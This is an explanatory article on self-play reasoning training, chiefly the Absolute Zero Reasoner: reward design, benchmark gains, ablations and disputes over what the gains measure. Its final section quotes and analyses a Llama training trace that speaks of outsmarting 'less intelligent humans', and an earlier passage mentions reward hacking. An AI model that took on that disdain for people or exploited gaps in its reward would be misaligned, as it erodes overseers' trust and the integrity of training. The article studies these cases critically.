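# Language models that train on problems they set themselves: Absolute Zero and related self-play systems

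## How a language model can train on problems it sets itself

In self-play training, a language model writes its own practice problems, attempts them, and learns from an automatic check of its answers. Most methods for teaching a model to reason use questions that people wrote or picked. Self-play instead uses new questions that the model, or a copy of it, keeps generating during training. Several research groups built such systems in 2025. The best known is the Absolute Zero Reasoner, which Zhao, Wu and colleagues trained on coding puzzles it wrote itself (*Absolute Zero*, 2025). They did this partly because good problems with reliable answers are scarce, and partly because they speculated that a system that had overtaken people would learn little from human problems.

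### From predicting text to reasoning

A language model starts as a neural network with random weights, the numbers that determine its output. During pretraining, developers feed it an enormous body of text, most of it by human writers, and adjust the weights so that the network gets better at predicting the next word or piece of a word. The result is a base model, which only continues text. Given an exam question, it may write an answer or another exam question, because both often follow a question on web pages.

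Most models used in products then go through instruction tuning, in which developers train them on requests paired with good replies and often reward replies that people would rate highly. An instruction-tuned model follows requests and usually refuses harmful ones. A self-play run can start from a base model or an instruction-tuned one. The choice affects how to interpret later safety tests, because a base model has no refusal training that self-play could undo.

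Both kinds of model can write out intermediate steps before answering. This text is called a chain of thought, and a simple prompt such as "Let's think step by step" can elicit it. One instance of this text is called a trace.

Reinforcement learning can make these traces longer and more effective. The model attempts a problem several times, each attempt earns a numerical reward, and the training algorithm shifts the weights so that well-rewarded attempts become more likely. In the usual version, the reward comes from a second neural network that imitates human ratings. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for training language models, put a checking function in that network's place and named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For a prompt x and a response y, training maximises

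v(x, y) − β · KL

where v is the checker's score, KL measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, and β sets the price of drifting.

*Tulu 3* applied this step after instruction and preference tuning. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek applied it directly to a base model, without first showing the model any worked solutions. Researchers call this the "zero" setting. The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, made 16 attempts at each question. One rule checked the final answer and another checked the layout, and the algorithm then compared each attempt with the others in its group:

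advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training made attempts that scored above the average more likely and those that scored below it less likely. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the model's average accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning traces grew longer, and the word "wait" suddenly became more common in them as the model went back over earlier steps. Some traces mixed English and Chinese. The reward depended only on the answer and the layout, so it did not encourage readable reasoning.

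"Zero" here means zero example solutions. The questions and their correct answers still came from outside the model, and *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of DeepSeek's reasoning models, says the sources of that data are unknown. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) tried the zero setting on a range of base models and found that reward design, the difficulty of the data and the models' existing abilities all shaped the reasoning behaviour that emerged. DeepSeek's finished product, R1, went through further stages that R1-Zero did not, including training with rewards from a safety model, which the company had trained on 106,000 prompts with responses marked safe or unsafe.

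### Proposer, solver and verifier

Self-play also removes the question list. A proposer writes a task, a solver attempts it, and a verifier checks the answer. The proposer and the solver are often the same model with different prompts. The verifier can run a program, take a vote among the solver's answers, or use a model as a judge.

Suppose the proposer writes a short program that takes a list of numbers, removes the even ones, squares the rest and adds them up, and picks the list 3, 4, 5 as the input. The verifier runs the program and records the result, 9 + 25 = 34, so no person writes the problem or the answer. The solver then receives the program and the input, but not the result, and makes eight attempts to predict it. Six attempts give 34. One gives 50 because it also squared the 4, and one gives 8 because it skipped the squaring. The solve rate is 6/8, or 0.75. With a reward of 1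 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the advantage formula gives each right attempt about +0.58 and each wrong attempt about −1.73, so the update makes both mistakes less likely.

Rewarding the proposer for difficulty alone does not work. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, explains that rewarding only solver failure pushes the tasks toward unsolvable noise, while rewarding only success encourages trivial ones. In the example, a proposer rewarded only for failure could write a program that scrambles a number through a million rounds of arithmetic. The program runs in a moment, the solver fails all eight times, and the proposer gets the full reward. The solver learns nothing, because all eight attempts receive the same reward, which equals the group average and makes every advantage zero.

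Many systems therefore use a learnability reward based on the solve rate p. In the survey, this reward is p(1 − p), which is zero when the solver always or never succeeds and peaks at 0.25 when half the attempts succeed. The example task would earn about 0.19. The expression is also the variance of a pass-or-fail reward, so the proposer earns most on tasks where the solver's results vary most, which provide the strongest training signal. The reward is still only a proxy for how much the solver can learn, because a yes-or-no question that the solver can only guess at also has a solve rate near one half and earns close to the maximum while teaching nothing. Yang and colleagues add that estimates of the solve rate may be noisy early in training.

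### Self-play before 2025

The idea predates language models. Zhao and colleagues trace it to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in 2003 described a learner with two competing modules. The modules jointly designed experiments, which were random at first, and bet on the results. Either module could veto an experiment. When their predictions differed, the system checked which was right, rewarded that module and penalised the other. The loser then learned from the winner, so the same question brought no further reward and both modules were pushed toward new ones. This design already addressed the problem of trivial tasks, because a question earned no reward if both modules made the same prediction.

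*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) presented AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that is a well-known success of self-play. It began with random weights and the rules of the game, and trained by playing against itself. With some 5,000 specialised chips generating games, it overtook the chess engine Stockfish after four hours of training. The fully trained version played Stockfish 100 times without a loss. AlphaZero did not need to invent problems, because chess has a fixed starting position and rules that determine who won, so the task stayed the same while the opponent improved.

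Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, moved the choice of task inside the loop. An agent called Alice sets a task by doing it: it moves through a simulated world, perhaps flips a light switch, and stops. A second agent, Bob, must then undo the changes or, if the world resets, repeat them. Bob loses reward for every step it takes. Alice's reward is

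γ · max(0, Bob's time − Alice's time)

where γ is a scaling constant. If Alice takes 5 steps and Bob takes 12, Alice earns 7γ. Long, wandering tasks cost Alice its own time, so its best strategy is to find the simplest task that Bob cannot yet complete. Alice's own performance also shows that the task is possible, at least where the world can reset or where actions are reversible. In a toy corridor, an Alice that moved at random helped Bob at first and held it back later, because Bob never got to practise long journeys.

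Mathematics is closer to the language-model case. A formal proof system can check a proof, but Poesia, Broman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* that its rules do not determine which statements are worth proving. In their system, Minimo, a single language model with random initial weights learned to propose conjectures in logic, arithmetic and group theory and to guide the search for their proofs, given only the axioms. A constraint on the model's output guaranteed that every conjecture was well formed, and training aimed for conjectures that were hard but provable. Minimo also got better at proving theorems from a logic textbook, although none of them appeared in its training.

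By 2025 the player was a pretrained language model. Such a model can write a working program before self-play begins, so the range of possible tasks widens to whatever it can express and a verifier can check. It also starts with skills, habits and turns of phrase from human text, whereas AlphaZero's style of play came from its own games. If a pretrained model shows some tendency after self-play, the loop may have created it, strengthened it, or left it unchanged. The model also writes sentences, some of which may be about people, while AlphaZero produced moves and estimates of the result.

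### What people still supply

It is easy to read too much into the phrase "zero data". Yang and colleagues place training methods on a five-level ladder according to what people must keep providing while the model learns. They state that even the upper levels do not imply an absence of human objectives, data, tools or environments. People typically enter a self-play system in these places:

- Pretraining text. The model learned language, mathematics and programming from material that people wrote, and this is by far the largest human contribution.
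- Prompts. People write the instructions for each role. The proposer prompts that Zhao and colleagues wrote ask for a snippet that "demands deep algorithmic reasoning" from a "test subject", and describe the exercise as "meant to be an I.Q. test".
- The environment. People choose the verifier and the reward formula. A Python interpreter can check a program's output, and it has no way to check an essay.
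- Filters. People decide which proposals count as valid. Absolute Zero rejects programs that use certain packages or that give different outputs on two runs.
- Seed examples. Absolute Zero began with one, a function that returns its input unchanged, although the base model could have started the loop without it.

Prompts matter most when a model's reasoning trace looks strange. A model told to write a hard test for someone will often write about the intended test-taker in its trace.

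The abstract of the first version of *Absolute Zero* described a model that improves "without relying on any external data". In the version for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, the phrase became "any external human or distillation data". Distillation data is text from one model that another model learns to imitate. The new wording more accurately describes what the loop leaves out, which is human-written problems and a stronger model's solutions, though it too makes sense only if one sets pretraining aside. But the later abstract still contains the clause "trained entirely without external data".

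### Four kinds of evidence about a disposition

Benchmarks measure which problems a model can solve, but self-play might also change the model's dispositions, meaning how it tends to behave across many prompts. A single output is not enough to establish a disposition. Four kinds of evidence bear on claims about dispositions, and they differ considerably in strength.

The Absolute Zero trace about outsmarting humans proves that the model can produce such text under certain conditions. Models choose their words partly at random, and a training run generates many traces, so a few odd ones are expected. A single trace isn't enough to tell how common such text is, or whether the model would have written it before self-play.

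To measure how often troubling traces occur, researchers fix a rule for what counts as troubling, apply it to every trace or to a random sample, and report the share. That share means little without the same count for the starting model on the same prompts. If a reader finds nothing troubling in 300 randomly chosen traces, the true rate could still be as high as about 1% at the usual 95% confidence level, or about ten thousand traces in a run of a million.

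For a more controlled comparison, researchers send the same harmful requests to the model before and after self-play. They record the safe rate (the share of prompts that get a harmless response) and the refusal rate (the share that get a refusal). The two rates can differ because a muddled or irrelevant reply is harmless without being a refusal. These tests do not cover what the model writes unprompted while inventing puzzles.

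Reward hacking, in which a model exploits its training reward, is evidence from the training loop itself. Yang and colleagues point to judge models that reward responses containing only punctuation. A solver that learns to produce such responses is exploiting a gap between the reward and its purpose, even if no trace contains an alarming sentence. Finding out whether the habit carries over to other tasks requires separate tests. The absence of reward hacking is also hard to interpret, because a strict verifier may have left little to exploit.

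## Absolute Zero Reasoner: coding puzzles checked by running the code

In May 2025 Zhao and colleagues released the Absolute Zero Reasoner, in which one language model writes and solves coding puzzles while a Python interpreter checks the answers. They chose code because a program can describe almost any computation, and running it determines the right answer. The team applied the method to several open models, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series, and tested the trained models on coding and mathematics problems written by people.

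### One program, three puzzles

Every task comes from a triplet of a program, an input, and the output the program returns for that input. The solver receives part of the triplet and has to supply the rest. The program from the earlier example, which drops the even numbers from a list and sums the squares of the rest, can be used for all three types of task.

That example was a deduction task. The proposer wrote the program and the input 3, 4, 5, and the solver had to trace the code to predict the output, 34.

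In abduction, the proposer again writes a program and an input, but the solver receives the program and the output, 34, and has to find an input that produces it. The interpreter runs the program on the solver's answer and compares the outputs, so 5, 3 is as good an answer as 3, 4, 5. Solvers tend to work by trial and error. In one trace that the team published, the model has to find an input that gives 1, works through the program on several lists that fail, and ends with the list 2, −1, 1, which differs from the proposer's input but still counts as correct.

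In an induction task, the solver writes the program. The proposer receives an existing program, writes new inputs for it (ten in the published example) and adds a message about what the program does. The interpreter computes the outputs. The solver then receives the message and half of the input-output pairs. Its program has to reproduce the other half too, so the solver cannot pass by hard-coding the visible pairs with if-statements. The message narrows the choice of programs, because infinitely many fit any finite set of pairs.

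### How the system stores and filters tasks

A run starts with one triplet, whose program returns its input unchanged. Before training begins, the model uses this triplet as an example to write more, which then serve as examples for further ones. These triplets fill two buffers, one for deduction and one for abduction. The model also writes inputs and messages for the same programs to fill a third buffer, for induction.

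During training, each prompt to propose a deduction or abduction task contains six random triplets from the buffer for that task type and an instruction to write something different. Every valid new triplet goes into the buffer, whatever reward it earned. When the model writes too few valid tasks to fill a batch, older ones fill the rest. A puzzle that no attempt solved can therefore return later as an example for the proposer or as practice for the solver.

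A proposal has to pass three checks. First, the program must run on its input without an error and return something. Second, it must not use any of 15 forbidden Python modules and functions, which cover random numbers, the clock, other processes, parts of the operating system and hashing. Hashes are very hard to run backwards, so banning them removes one easy way to make abduction puzzles that are practically impossible to solve. Third, the program must give the same output on two runs, which doesn't prove that it is deterministic but catches most programs that are not. A hand-written scrambler like the million-round program described earlier would still pass all three checks, and only the proposer's reward discourages it.

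Zhao and colleagues shaped these tasks considerably. They chose Python, divided the work into three types, and wrote proposer prompts that suggest trees, heaps, graphs, recursion, backtracking and dynamic programming. For induction, the instruction is that the puzzle should be challenging but "not impossible for them to solve", where "them" means the test subject. So the model is told to propose hard but solvable tasks before it has received any reward. Some of the tasks the team describes, such as dynamic programming problems, closely match the prompts' suggestions.

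### What earns a reward

The solver earns 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong answer in the right format and −1 for a response with formatting errors. For the proposer, a program that fails the checks counts as a formatting error. A valid proposal earns a learnability reward instead. The solver makes eight attempts at the task, and if s is the share that succeed, the proposer's reward is

0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and 1 − s otherwise.

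The p(1 − p) formula from the previous section behaves differently, as a comparison shows:

| Successes in eight attempts | Absolute Zero's reward | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.109 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.188 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

The formula used by Zhao and colleagues gives the highest reward to a task that the solver got right only once in eight attempts. Most people would call that task hard, though Zhao and colleagues write that tasks of "moderate difficulty" earn the most.

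The formula matches the description more closely once chance is taken into account. If the solver's true chance of success on a task is p and the attempts are independent, the proposer's average reward is (1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸, where the second term accounts for the times when all eight attempts fail. When p is one in eight, the solver fails all eight attempts about a third of the time and the proposer gets no reward, so the average reward is only about 0.53. The average is highest, at 0.65, when p is about 26%, meaning the solver gets the task wrong about three times in four.

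The exact shape of the reward may not matter much. Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, retrained the system with a reward that peaks at a solve rate of one half, and final validation accuracy fell by 2%. To test whether the proposer's tasks became harder over time, they also took 800 deduction questions from different points in the training of the 7B (seven-billion-parameter) coder model and had the trained model and its starting model answer each one eight times. Later questions were harder, and the trained model wrote longer answers to them. Zhao and colleagues likewise found that the proposed programs became more complex and more varied, although the reward measured neither.

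To update the weights, the system compares each response's reward with the average for its role and task type. Two roles and three task types make six separate averages, or baselines. For instance, a correct abduction answer is compared with the average reward for solving abduction tasks in that batch. DeepSeek-R1-Zero instead averages rewards separately for each question, so a puzzle that the solver always fails leaves the weights unchanged. In Absolute Zero, a failed attempt at such a puzzle scores below its group's average, so the update makes that response less likely, and bad tasks can therefore do some harm as well as waste effort.

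The training objective has no penalty for drifting from the starting model, unlike the objective in *Tulu 3*, which weights such a penalty with β. The algorithm limits the size of each update, but the changes can still add up over the 500 steps of a run.

### Benchmark scores

The team tested the models on three sets of programming problems and six sets of mathematics problems. The mathematics sets include MATH-500, with 500 competition problems, and the AIME competitions of 2024 and 2025, with 30 questions each. The overall score is the mean of the coding average and the mathematics average. Each model gave one answer per question, always choosing the most likely next word.

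| Starting model | Coding | Mathematics | Overall | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 40.7 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 40.2 → 50.4 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 40.1 → 53.3 | 13.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.0 → 55.2 | 27.5 → 38.4 | 39.8 → 46.8 | 7.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 | 16.0 → 19.2 | 3.2 |

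The 7B coder model drew attention by scoring 50.4 after practising only on its own puzzles. The best rival of that size, Open-Reasoner-Zero, scored 48.6 after training on 57,000 human-curated problems in mathematics and science.

The two models had different starting points, though. Open-Reasoner-Zero began from the general Qwen2.5-7B. Absolute Zero reached 46.8 from the same model, so training on curated problems still gave a slightly better result. Among models that began from the coder version, Absolute Zero scored 50.4, while the best AceCoder model, which had trained on 22,000 coding problems, scored 44.3. In mathematics alone, three models trained on curated mathematics data beat the 39.1 scored by Absolute Zero's 7B coder model, and the best of them scored 45.8. Absolute Zero led in the overall score because it did well in both mathematics and coding. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B,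 which Alibaba had trained on about a million examples with further reinforcement learning, scored 46.7 overall, almost the same as Absolute Zero's 46.8 from the base model with no examples.

The improvement in mathematics is striking because all the puzzles were about code. Zhao and colleagues compare Absolute Zero's gains of 10.9 and 15.2 points in mathematics with an average of 0.65 for six models that trained on human coding problems. Four of the six began from instruction-tuned models, which had less room to improve, since the ordinary instruction-tuned 7B model already scored 37.0 in mathematics. The two that began from the coder model, as Absolute Zero's best version did, gained 3.6 and 4.6 points, still much less than either of Absolute Zero's gains.

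The team also concludes that larger models gain more. Gains rise with size in the coder series, but the 14B model has an oddly low starting score. Before training, it scored 20.2 in mathematics, below the 7B model's 23.9. On Minerva, a set of 272 quantitative questions, it scored 10.7, against 18.4 for the 3B model. The largest of the three models is unlikely to have been the worst at mathematics, so some of its 13.2-point gain probably came from overcoming trouble with the test format. The general Qwen2.5 models do not have this anomaly, and their gains rose much less with size, from 7.0 points at 7B to about 8.0 at 14B.

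Training did not improve every score. On HumanEval+, one of the programming sets, the general 7B model fell from 73.2 to 71.3 and the general 14B model from 78.0 to 70.7.

These scores are now mainly of historical interest. The best 7B version answered 20.0% of the AIME 2024 questions, 10.0% of the AIME 2025 questions and 72.6% of MATH-500. *Rectifying LLM Thought from Lens of Optimization* (2025) reports that Qwen3-8B, a later model of about the same size, scores 75.2%, 66.5% and 96.8% on the same sets, averaged over several attempts. The strongest models of late 2026 are much more capable than Qwen3-8B.

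### Which parts of the loop mattered

Zhao and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time, using the general 7B model.

| Version | Coding | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| Deduction tasks only | 54.6 | 32.0 | 43.3 |
| Deduction and abduction, no induction | 54.2 | 33.3 | 43.8 |
| No earlier tasks in the proposer's prompt | 54.4 | 33.1 | 43.8 |
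| Proposer not trained | 54.8 | 36.0 | 45.4 |
| Full system | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |

The trained versions have nearly the same coding scores and differ mostly in mathematics. Removing induction tasks lowered the overall score by 3.0 points, as did replacing the six example tasks with a fixed prompt.

Leaving the proposer untrained lowered the score by only 1.4 points. In that version, the current model still wrote the tasks but received no reward for writing good ones, and it kept 5.6 points of the full system's 7.0-point gain. The proposer's reward is meant to let the model find the tasks it can learn most from, and it contributed about a fifth of the improvement. Some of that fifth could be due to chance, because each version has only one score. The team suggests that proposer training may not be the most critical factor for now, and that the two roles may interfere with each other when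 one model learns both.

Chae and colleagues nonetheless call the proposer the critical component, because it supplies varied and increasingly difficult questions. Both views can be right, because a solver needs a steady supply of fresh, checkable tasks, and a capable model with a detailed prompt can provide most of that without being trained to set questions. The examples in the prompt probably help by keeping the tasks varied, which would explain why removing them did more damage than removing the reward.

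### What the higher scores measure

Zhao and colleagues present their results as evidence that general reasoning skill can emerge without curated problems from the relevant domain. Other work from 2025 gives reason for caution about this conclusion, especially for Qwen2.5 models.

A model can score higher just by learning to format its answers correctly. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting models' scores reported in seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for language models with official or standardised figures. In most of the papers, the starting scores were far too low. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than its starting model did when evaluated properly. Better prompts, suitable sampling settings and a few worked examples could have produced the same improvement without training. The 14B coder model's low starting score suggests that this effect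 also accounts for some of Absolute Zero's reported gains.

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a Qwen model specialised in mathematics, with a series of increasingly useless rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500 started at 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, and rewarding only answers that matched a wrong label raised it by 24.1. Rewarding responses by coin toss still raised it by 21.4 points, so most of the gain required no information about which answers were right. On the general Qwen2.5-7B, one of Absolute Zero's starting models, every reward except the random one gave clear improvements, including the reward for wrong answers. Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models mostly stayed flat or got worse under the useless rewards.

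Shao and colleagues traced part of the effect to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of reasoning about mathematics by writing Python code, which it cannot run. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time when they included code and 28.0% when they didn't. During training, the share of answers with code rose from 65% to over 90%, even when the rewards were useless. This could matter a great deal for Absolute Zero, which makes a model practise tracing Python for hundreds of training steps. If coder models share the habit, self-play on code may raise their mathematics scores partly by making them write code in more of their answers. This is a guess, and testing it would require counting how many of the models' mathematics answers contain code before and after training.

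Random rewards can strengthen a model's existing habits, and a later version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes this to the limit that the training algorithm places on each update. In an example from *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the limit is 20% in either direction, so the upper bound for a word with a probability of 0.85 would be 1.02, which no probability can reach. The limit therefore corrects large falls in that word's probability but never corrects rises, and random rewards make likely words even likelier. Absolute Zero's algorithm has the same kind of limit. Its rewards carry information, since the interpreter checks answers correctly, but we cannot tell from that alone how much of the improvement came from the information. None of the four ablations replaced the correctness reward with a random one, which would have tested this directly.

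Wu and colleagues explain the Qwen results more simply, by proposing that the test questions were in the models' pretraining data. They gave several models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, the general Qwen2.5-7B in 21.2% and Llama-3.1-8B in 3.8%. None of the three did so for any problem in LiveMathBench, a newer set. The team then generated arithmetic problems that could not have been in any model's training data. Training on these with correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, even beyond the best of 16 attempts by the starting model. Random rewards gave no reliable gain, and inverted ones quickly ruined its performance. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly hypothesises that useless rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

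Leaked questions can explain only part of Absolute Zero's improvement. Without MATH-500, the 7B coder model's average on the other five mathematics sets rose from 17.8 to 32.4. Wu and colleagues found signs of leakage in two of those five, AMC and AIME 2024, but almost none in Minerva, where the coder model's score rose from 17.3 to 36.4. They tested related Qwen models rather than the coder models, so their figures are only a rough guide to leakage in the coder models. The 14B model's starting score on Minerva was also strangely low, so better formatting may account for some of the rise on Minerva. AIME 2025 has little leakage too, but the coder model improved there only from one correct answer to three.

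Chen et al. (2026) dispute the leakage explanation in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They argue that useless rewards can also improve results in uncontaminated settings, and they point out that none of the training datasets appear among the listed sources of Qwen2.5-Math's data. A list of sources is weaker evidence than a test of what the model can recite, but it does count against a simple overlap. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), an overview of the dispute, describes three competing explanations: amplified habits, leaked questions and the general strength of the model. It leaves the question open because the experiments differ in their prompts, models and update limits.

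Absolute Zero raised Llama-3.1-8B's overall score from 16.0 to 19.2. Llama could reproduce few of the test questions and mostly failed to benefit from useless rewards in the experiments of Shao and colleagues, so its improvement makes it less likely that the whole method depends on a peculiarity of Qwen. But the gain was small and the results were mixed. Nearly all of the coding improvement came from LiveCodeBench, where the score rose from 0.0 to 8.5, and the starting score of zero suggests that the model could not produce the expected format. On MBPP+, another programming set, the score fell from 53.7 to 50.8. The rise on Minerva, from 5.5 to 14.0, is better evidence of improvement.

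*SimpleRL-Zoo* trained the same Llama model on 8,500 human-written mathematics problems, and it reached 20.5 overall, slightly better than the self-play version. The same Absolute Zero run also produced the trace about outsmarting humans. Llama may not be as clean a control as it seemed. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo model with random rewards on strings of random text. Adding a written instruction to solve a mathematics problem sharply changed the outcome, which suggests that the instruction alone can bring out useful behaviour for training to reinforce. The same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

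### New abilities or better use of old ones

Even a real improvement in accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that a model learned to do something new. Researchers usually investigate this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt. It will almost certainly fail on a single attempt, but with 256 attempts it has about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. If training raises the chance per attempt to 60%, the model becomes far more useful, but it could already solve the problem before training.

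Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, applied this measure to many models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Two of them, Andrew Zhao and Gao Huang, also worked on Absolute Zero. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the starting models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a 32B starting model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

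Lucky guesses could inflate such figures in mathematics, so Yue and colleagues also read the model's reasoning. They checked 25 problems that the starting model had solved but rarely got right, all from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. For 24 of them, at least one chain of thought was sound. In programming, a program is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance. They conclude that this kind of training makes good reasoning paths more likely without adding new ones, and that it can narrow the range of problems a model can solve. Training on a stronger model's solutions did add new reasoning patterns.

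Chae and colleagues ran the same test on Absolute Zero's 3B and 7B coder models. After self-play, the models did better than their starting versions when given few attempts at each problem, but worse when given many. The loss with many attempts was not statistically significant, so self-play may preserve the range of problems a model can solve better than ordinary reinforcement learning does. They found no sign that it extends that range. This is the most direct evidence on the question, and it favours the modest reading of Absolute Zero's results, at least for these two small models and the benchmarks tested.

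Yue and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that training cannot make a solution possible if its probability starts at zero, because training reinforces only responses the model has produced. The argument is sound but rarely applies in practice, because language models give almost every string of text some tiny probability. They acknowledge that even random typing would produce a correct solution given enough attempts. The practical question is whether training can make a solution common when the starting model would not have found it in any realistic number of tries.

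Some experiments indicate that it can. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes a family of programming puzzles on which a 4B Qwen3 model failed in all 128 attempts. After staged reinforcement learning on 742 such puzzles, it solved all 100 test puzzles. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) reports that the developers of ProRL, a method for unusually long training runs, make a similar claim about problems that the base model had not solved despite extensive sampling. People chose or designed the tasks in these experiments, so the results do not show that a self-play proposer would find suitable problems.

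*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that the two sides are partly disagreeing about words. A model that gets each step of a ten-step problem right 70% of the time will complete about 3% of such problems. At 95% per step, it will complete about 60%. The model has learned no new kind of step, but it can now do something it almost never did before, and the paper counts this reliable chaining as a new capability. Absolute Zero's deduction tasks look like good practice for chaining, because they make a model follow a program through many small operations. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review of the wider debate, calls it unresolved and suggests that the answer depends on how close the starting model already is to solving the task. On this view, training sharpens what the model can already do and may produce new behaviour near the edge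 of its competence.

If that is right, the choice of tasks matters more than Absolute Zero's ablations suggest. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that some problems a model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training. It attributes the decline in pass@k at high k to too much practice on problems the model can already solve. When training used only problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above that of the starting model. Absolute Zero gives its proposer no reward for such tasks. The rule is reasonable because eight failures don't show whether a task is difficult or merely noise. Human-written problem sets avoid this difficulty because somebody has already judged the problems worth solving.

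## The Absolute Zero trace about outsmarting humans

The Llama-3.1-8B version of Absolute Zero gained less on the benchmarks than any other model in the comparison, but it produced the trace that worried its developers. At step 132 of a 500-step run, the model wrote two short paragraphs of reasoning that began with an instruction to design "an absolutely ludicrous and convoluted Python function" that would keep machine learning models "such as Snippi" guessing "and your peers puzzling". The stated aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans", and the trace ended with "This is for the brains behind the future."

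Zhao and colleagues call this the "uh-oh moment". They list it among their main findings, describe it as unexpected and potentially unsafe, and conclude that such self-play still needs human oversight. They write that they saw "several instances" of worrying reasoning from the Llama model, but they print only this one and don't say how often it occurred. They report none from the Qwen models.

"Several" is hard to interpret without knowing how many traces the team read. Each training step used 64 responses per task type in each role, so a full run involved about 96,000 proposer responses and as many solver responses. Estimating solve rates took up to eight further attempts per proposal, or as many as 768,000 in total. If the team found five troubling proposer responses, the rate would be about one in 19,000 if they had read all of them, but 5% if they had read only a hundred.

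### The prompt behind the trace

The published figure shows only the model's reasoning, without the prompt before it or the program after it. The model was planning a function for others to puzzle over, so it was almost certainly in the proposer role. Its wording closely matches the proposer's prompt for deduction tasks, which suggests it was writing one of those.

| In the trace | In the deduction proposer's prompt |
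|---|---|
| "extremely difficult to deduce the output from the input" | "deep algorithmic reasoning to deduce the output from the input" |
| models "guessing" and peers "puzzling" | a "test subject" who has to work out the output |
| "outsmart", "intelligent", "less intelligent" | "meant to be an I.Q. test" |
| "Snippi" | "snippet", at least nine times |
| "machines", "humans", "the brains behind the future" | nothing similar |

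The link between "Snippi" and "snippet" is a guess, but the other matches are close. The prompt sets up a test of intelligence without specifying whether the subject is a person or a machine. The model added both, along with the idea that the humans are less intelligent. In context, "these groups" are the models and peers who would receive the puzzle, so outsmarting them means setting a puzzle they can't solve.

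The trace also reads more like an assignment than a plan. It opens with a command and mentions "your peers", as if someone were instructing a puzzle-writer. This is typical of a base model, which may follow one instruction with another. The training template opened the reasoning section before the model began to write, so anything the model wrote there counted as its reasoning, even a reworded version of the prompt.

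### Three possible explanations

A Chinese-language blog post, *「Reasoning, RLVR」论文*, gives the most alarming explanation, that training was giving the model a goal of beating humans. It treats the stated aim as a sign of power-seeking and the phrase "less intelligent humans" as a sign that the model gives human welfare less weight. It also predicts that, without human feedback, such tendencies will grow as models become more capable.

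A developer who found a sentence like this would be right to investigate it. But the stated aim concerns a puzzle, and the trace contains no plan to take anything from people or do anything to them. The only test-taker during training was the same model in the solver role, and the reward did not depend on what the proposer wrote about humans. Calling people less intelligent is also different from caring less about their welfare. As for whether such statements increase with capability, the Llama model had by far the lowest scores of the models Zhao and colleagues trained, and they report no similar traces from the stronger ones, though they may not have searched those as carefully.

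A simpler explanation is that the model was echoing its prompt in language it had learned from people. Human text contains many boasts about difficult puzzles and deliberately unreadable code, as well as stories about machines that look down on humans. This explains the shared wording and the command at the start, but not why only the Llama model produced such traces, since the team used the same prompts for every model. Something about Llama's pretraining or its limited ability may also have mattered, or the team may have missed similar traces in other models' output.

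Even if the words came from the prompt and pretraining, the reward could have made them more common. The proposer gets the most reward for tasks that the solver usually fails, and Zhao and colleagues describe the relationship between the roles as "mildly adversarial", because a higher reward for one often means a lower reward for the other. Each update affects the whole response, including the reasoning. If the trace led to a program that the solver got right once in eight attempts, the response would have received 0.875, the highest possible reward. The update would then have made all of its words more likely, including "outsmart", whether or not they helped to make the puzzle hard. If the program crashed instead, the response would have received −1, and the update would have made the same words less likely. The published figure doesn't include the reward, so either could have happened.

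Some indirect evidence suggests that the proposer learned to write convoluted code. Zhao and colleagues compared its programs with those that the solver later wrote for the same functions in induction tasks. The proposer's programs were more complex by 0.27 on average, on a scale where a simple if-statement adds 1. The difference is small, and it could also mean that the solver writes tidier code.

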